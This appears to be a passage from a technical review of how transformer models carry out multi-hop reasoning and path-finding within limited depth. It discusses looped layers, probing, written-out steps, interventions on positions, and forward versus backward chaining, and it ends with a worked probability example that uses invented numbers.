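Six passes through one layer work as well as six separate layers, which have six times as many parameters. The gain over a single pass must therefore come from depth or from how repetition affects training, not from more weights. Six layers are also too few for 32 separate hops, which rules out a single chain.

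However, the exact cutoff in this experiment is hard to trust. The sequences use four letters, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy, but a one-layer model reached 49%. A three-layer model reached 97% at 16 hops, although the construction of Sanford and colleagues covers only three hops with three layers. The sequences may contain clues that make some hops unnecessary.

Saunshi and colleagues also used synthetic arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others, up to four levels deep. One layer solved 24.5% of the problems with one pass, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Most of the gain came in the first four passes, which fits the maximum of four levels. Eight separate layers also solved 73.2%, so something other than depth probably caused the remaining errors.

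*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in each pass. The prompt lists the edges of a directed 16-node cycle in random order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops between 1 and 15. The model must name the node where the walk ends. Every intermediate node is known, so linear probes can show when each one appears in the network.

Sesodia and colleagues trained five copies of each model. At the learning rate they used first, all five copies of a four-layer block applied eight times solved every hop count, while no copy of an ordinary 32-layer model did. No model that applied eight or fewer layers in total succeeded, but some looped models that applied 16 did. This fits a single chain that advances one hop per layer, which needs 16 layers for 15 hops, or nine if it takes the shorter way round the cycle. However, they tested the shallow models at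 only one learning rate.

When Sesodia and colleagues cut the learning rate to about a third of its original value, four of the five 32-layer models solved the task. At the original rate, two of five succeeded if the researchers also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the next token. Neither change added depth, so the earlier failure came from training. The same check would be useful whenever a deeper model fails, for example on the star graphs where extra layers did not help Xu and colleagues' models.

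The probes also show that the number of layers per hop is not fixed, even among three models that each apply 32 layers in total. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block with 16 passes took about one hop per pass in two of three copies, finishing by pass 12 and staying at the answer. A four-layer block with eight passes also took about one hop per pass, while an eight-layer block with four passes took several hops in a single pass.

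The 32-layer model trained at the lower learning rate worked differently again. On four-hop questions, no node beyond the start was readable before layer 26, and then all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable by layer 30. Dividing 32 layers by four hops would give an estimate of eight layers per hop, but the visible part of the walk took only about one per hop.

A model can thus learn to fit the walk into the passes it has during training. Even if models trained with eight and 16 passes have the same cutoff, extra passes might still help a finished model. Sesodia and colleagues leave open what would happen if they ran a trained model for more passes. Their design would complicate this test because it adds a separate learned vector at the start of each pass, and a 17th pass would have no trained vector.

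### Writing out the steps

If a model fails when it answers directly but succeeds when it first writes out the path, it can evidently carry out each single step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that gradient descent can train even a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees when it writes out the steps, and that the trained model also works on new trees.

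The proof covers two tasks. The model needs only one attention head to write the path from the goal to the root. It needs two heads to give the path from the root to the goal, because it first writes the backward path and then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and the other keeps track of the stage and switches direction when the root appears. The transformer in the proof is simpler than a real one because it has no MLP and receives each edge as a single vector, so no layer has to join the edge's two nodes.

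This control can show that a model has learned the step, but it can't show that the model fails without writing out the path because it has too few layers. Training on written paths also gives the model the correct intermediate results, which makes the task easier to learn. To separate this effect from that of too few layers, an experimenter can include written paths in training but ask for a direct answer in the test.

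Vompa and Tammet ran an experiment close to this one. They trained eight-layer models on both direct answers and written proofs, with a mask that kept the direct answer from using the proof. On the test set described above, these models' direct answers within the training range were right 86% of the time, compared with 66% for models trained only on direct answers. Both kinds of model had eight layers and wrote nothing before answering, so the 20-point difference came from training.

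A stricter test would limit how much the model can write. If one pass can cover r edges and the model writes c intermediate nodes, it makes c+1 searches, so

reach = (c + 1) × r

For a six-layer model that chains backward with r = 5, writing one node should move the cutoff from 5 edges to 10, and writing two should move it to 15. The experimenter would have to train the model to write every fifth node above the goal, on paths of varied lengths so that it learns when to stop. Equal jumps of 5 edges would be much stronger evidence of a depth limit than a general improvement from written reasoning, because there is no reason to expect better training to produce exactly that spacing.

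Many short attempts can rule out random errors, another cause of failure. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of written reasoning with a majority vote over many short ones. One of its problems has two separate paths of equal length. The model gets one end of one path and has to decide which of two other endpoints is connected to it.

One proof covers algorithms that can access the graph only by querying one node at a time for its neighbours. On paths of length m, m−1 queries are always enough, but an algorithm that makes (m−2)/2 or fewer is right exactly half the time. For m = 20, 19 queries are enough, but an algorithm that makes only nine does no better than guessing on each attempt, so voting over several attempts doesn't help.

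If the model has enough steps but sometimes makes a mistake, a majority vote over independent attempts helps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the model guesses between the two answers after any error, one attempt is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts is right more than 99% of the time. So if a vote leaves accuracy at chance, random mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

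Mirtaheri and colleagues found in experiments that shortening the reasoning slightly could require many more attempts, both in a small transformer trained for the task and in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. But the exact threshold in the proof doesn't apply to these models, because a transformer with several layers may follow more than one edge before it writes the next node.

### Removing parallel storage

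To find out how far a merging model's main chain gets without stored stretches of path, an experimenter has to stop other positions from storing chains but keep their single edges, which the main chain still needs. Brinkmann and colleagues came close to this when they replaced register tokens, but they measured the change in logits rather than the path length at which the model fails.

One way to distinguish a model that merges from one with a single chain is to let layer 1 join the two nodes of every edge, then freeze every position except the last. The frozen positions would hold the same single edges in all later layers, so only the last position could climb further. A six-layer model that merges should then fail beyond about five edges, or earlier if its last position normally does only part of the climbing. A model with a single chain should be unaffected.

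Freezing may also break the network for an unrelated reason, since later layers may depend on other changes that earlier layers make to the vectors. Short paths can be used to check for this. If accuracy stays high up to five edges and falls to chance at six, the stored chains probably extended the cutoff. If accuracy also falls on arms of two edges, the intervention has damaged something that the single chain needs.

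In the 12-layer model of Yao and colleagues, positions other than the last seem to do little. For four-hop questions, probes detected all the intermediate entities only at the last position, and replacing the vectors between the named entity and the last position had no effect on the answer. Replacing the last position's information about the first entity had the largest effect in layer 1, and replacing its information about the second entity had the largest effect in layers 2 and 3. A single chain should produce this pattern, which also fits the roughly linear growth in the number of layers. But the researchers examined one deep model trained on the larger dataset, not the shallow models whose cutoffs they measured.

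An experiment can also make merging less useful by changing the problem instead of intervening on the network. Two rules with one condition each are easy to merge, since "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" give "if A, then C". If each rule has three conditions, replacing each condition with the three that lead to it gives a rule with up to nine conditions. The number of possible combinations can grow exponentially, while forward chaining only has to check which conditions are already true.

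Vompa and Tammet compared rules with one condition and rules with three conditions in the same eight-layer model. With one condition, the right answer became readable for at least three-quarters of the problems after about log₂(proof depth) layers, or three layers for a six-step proof. With three conditions, reaching that point took about as many layers as the proof had steps. The first result suggests merging and the second suggests chaining, so one network may use both. A cutoff measured with one kind of rule may therefore not apply to the other.

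These probes show when an answer becomes readable but don't show how the model computed it. Vompa and Tammet treat their account of the algorithms as an interpretation, partly because the truth of intermediate statements also became readable across the prompt. Merging alone wouldn't produce that, since a merged rule from A to C can skip the intermediate statement B.

### Forward or backward

None of the tests so far distinguishes backward chaining from forward chaining. The two differ in which branches they must follow and the order in which they read the edges.

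On an ordinary star graph, a forward chain has to follow every arm, while a backward chain follows only the arm that leads to the goal. In the mirror image, several arms all run into the goal and the start is at the far end of one of them, so a forward chain has only one path to follow and a backward chain has to follow every arm.

In the mirrored graph, only one edge leaves the start, so a model asked for the next node could copy the answer. The experimenter has to ask instead for the node just before the goal on the path from the start. The prompt should also swap the places of the start and the goal, so that a difference in format isn't mistaken for a difference in direction.

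The experimenter can then add arms while keeping their length the same. If a model chains backward, its skill on ordinary stars should stay about the same, because it never follows the extra arms. On mirrored stars, its skill should fall once it has more candidates than it can store reliably. If it chains forward, the reverse should happen. If extra arms make little difference in either graph, the model may be merging, may have learned to search in whichever direction is easier, or may have enough room for all the candidates.

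The training data can also influence the direction of search. Training a model only on trees with a single root favors backward search, since each node has only one parent. Vompa and Tammet trained their models on written proofs that ran forward, which may have encouraged forward chaining in the direct answers. To find out which direction a model tends to search, an experimenter should train it on equal numbers of ordinary and mirrored graphs.

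Yes-or-no problems can hide a depth limit when the statement in question can't be proved. A forward chainer that runs out of layers would probably still answer no, because it hasn't derived the statement, and would be right. The experimenter should therefore report accuracy on provable problems separately. The unprovable ones otherwise seem useful for testing direction because, as Vompa and Tammet point out, the shortest proof has the same length in both directions, but the work needed to rule out a proof can differ. If no rule leads to the statement, for example, a backward search ends at once, while a forward search may go through many rounds.

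Interventions can test the order of the steps directly. Take the path S→A→B→C→G in a five-layer model whose search has to connect the start S with the goal G:

| Layer | Edge a backward chain reads | Edge a forward chain reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C→G | S→A |
| 3 | B→C | A→B |
| 4 | A→B | B→C |
| 5 | S→A | C→G |

If the experimenter blocks the last position from reading C→G in layer 2 only, a backward chain starts late and has too few layers left to finish. A forward chain should be affected only if the experimenter blocks the same edge in layer 5. The path has to be as long as the model can handle, because on a shorter one the backward chain could read the edge a layer later and still finish. If the model merges, the last position may get the edge from somewhere else, so the experimenter should repeat the test with stored chains disabled.

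The two directions sometimes pass through different nodes, which makes them easier to tell apart. In the 16-node cycle of Sesodia and colleagues, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward. Probes on their two-layer block with 16 passes detected all the nodes of the forward walk, one after another, although the backward walk was much shorter. But the question gives a start and a number of hops, with no goal, so this result provides little evidence about which direction a model would choose in path-finding.

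They also tested whether the model uses these nodes. During one walk, they replaced the state at the position where the model answers with the state from a walk that started elsewhere on the same cycle, then let the remaining passes run. Two of the three copies of the model always finished the walk the new state came from if the swap was made after pass 2 or later. For the third copy, this was true only for swaps after pass 6 or later.

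A harder version of the test used a state from a different cycle. If the state holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the edges of its own prompt. Only one of five copies did so, and none of those with 16 passes did. The states therefore seem to hold more than the current node, so an experimenter who swaps one in a path-finding model can't assume that the swap changes only one step of the chain.

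### How a match changes the odds

The following example uses invented numbers. A six-layer model trains on star graphs with arms of one to ten edges, and the experimenter has already ruled out shortcuts. Before the test, the experimenter gives backward chaining, forward chaining and incomplete merging a 20% probability each, and other training failures the remaining 40%.

The model then fails beyond exactly five edges. Suppose this result has a probability of 80% under either kind of chain, rather than 100%, because training might also have stopped the chain early, and 10% under each of the other two explanations. Multiplying backward chaining's starting probability by the probability of the result gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The products for all four explanations are 0.16, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. The probability of backward chaining is now 0.16/0.38, or 42%, and its odds have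 risen from 1:4 to 8:11.

Two more results follow. An eight-layer model with the same training fails beyond exactly seven edges, and hiding the goal's edge in layer 2 reduces accuracy to chance. Each cell gives the assumed chance of the result under that explanation, then the explanation's probability after the result:

| Explanation | Start | Cutoff at five edges | Cutoff at seven with eight layers | Hidden edge causes failure |
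|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chain | 20% | 80% → 42% | 80% → 49% | 90% → 94% |
| Forward chain | 20% | 80% → 42% | 80% → 49% | 5% → 5% |
| Incomplete merging | 20% | 10% → 5% | 10% → 1% | 30% → under 1% |
| Other training failure | 40% | 10% → 11% | 5% → 1% | 30% → under 1% |

The two cutoffs nearly rule out merging and training failure as explanations, but the probability of backward chaining stays below 50% until the last test, which is the only one that distinguishes backward from forward chaining.

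The calculation treats the results as independent under each explanation, although two models trained on the same data could fail for related reasons.

The first step depends heavily on the length of the training paths. If those paths had also ended at five edges, incomplete merging and other training failures might each have had a 50% chance of producing the same cutoff. The products would then be 0.16, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.20, and the match with L−1 would raise the probability of backward chaining from 20% to only 26%.
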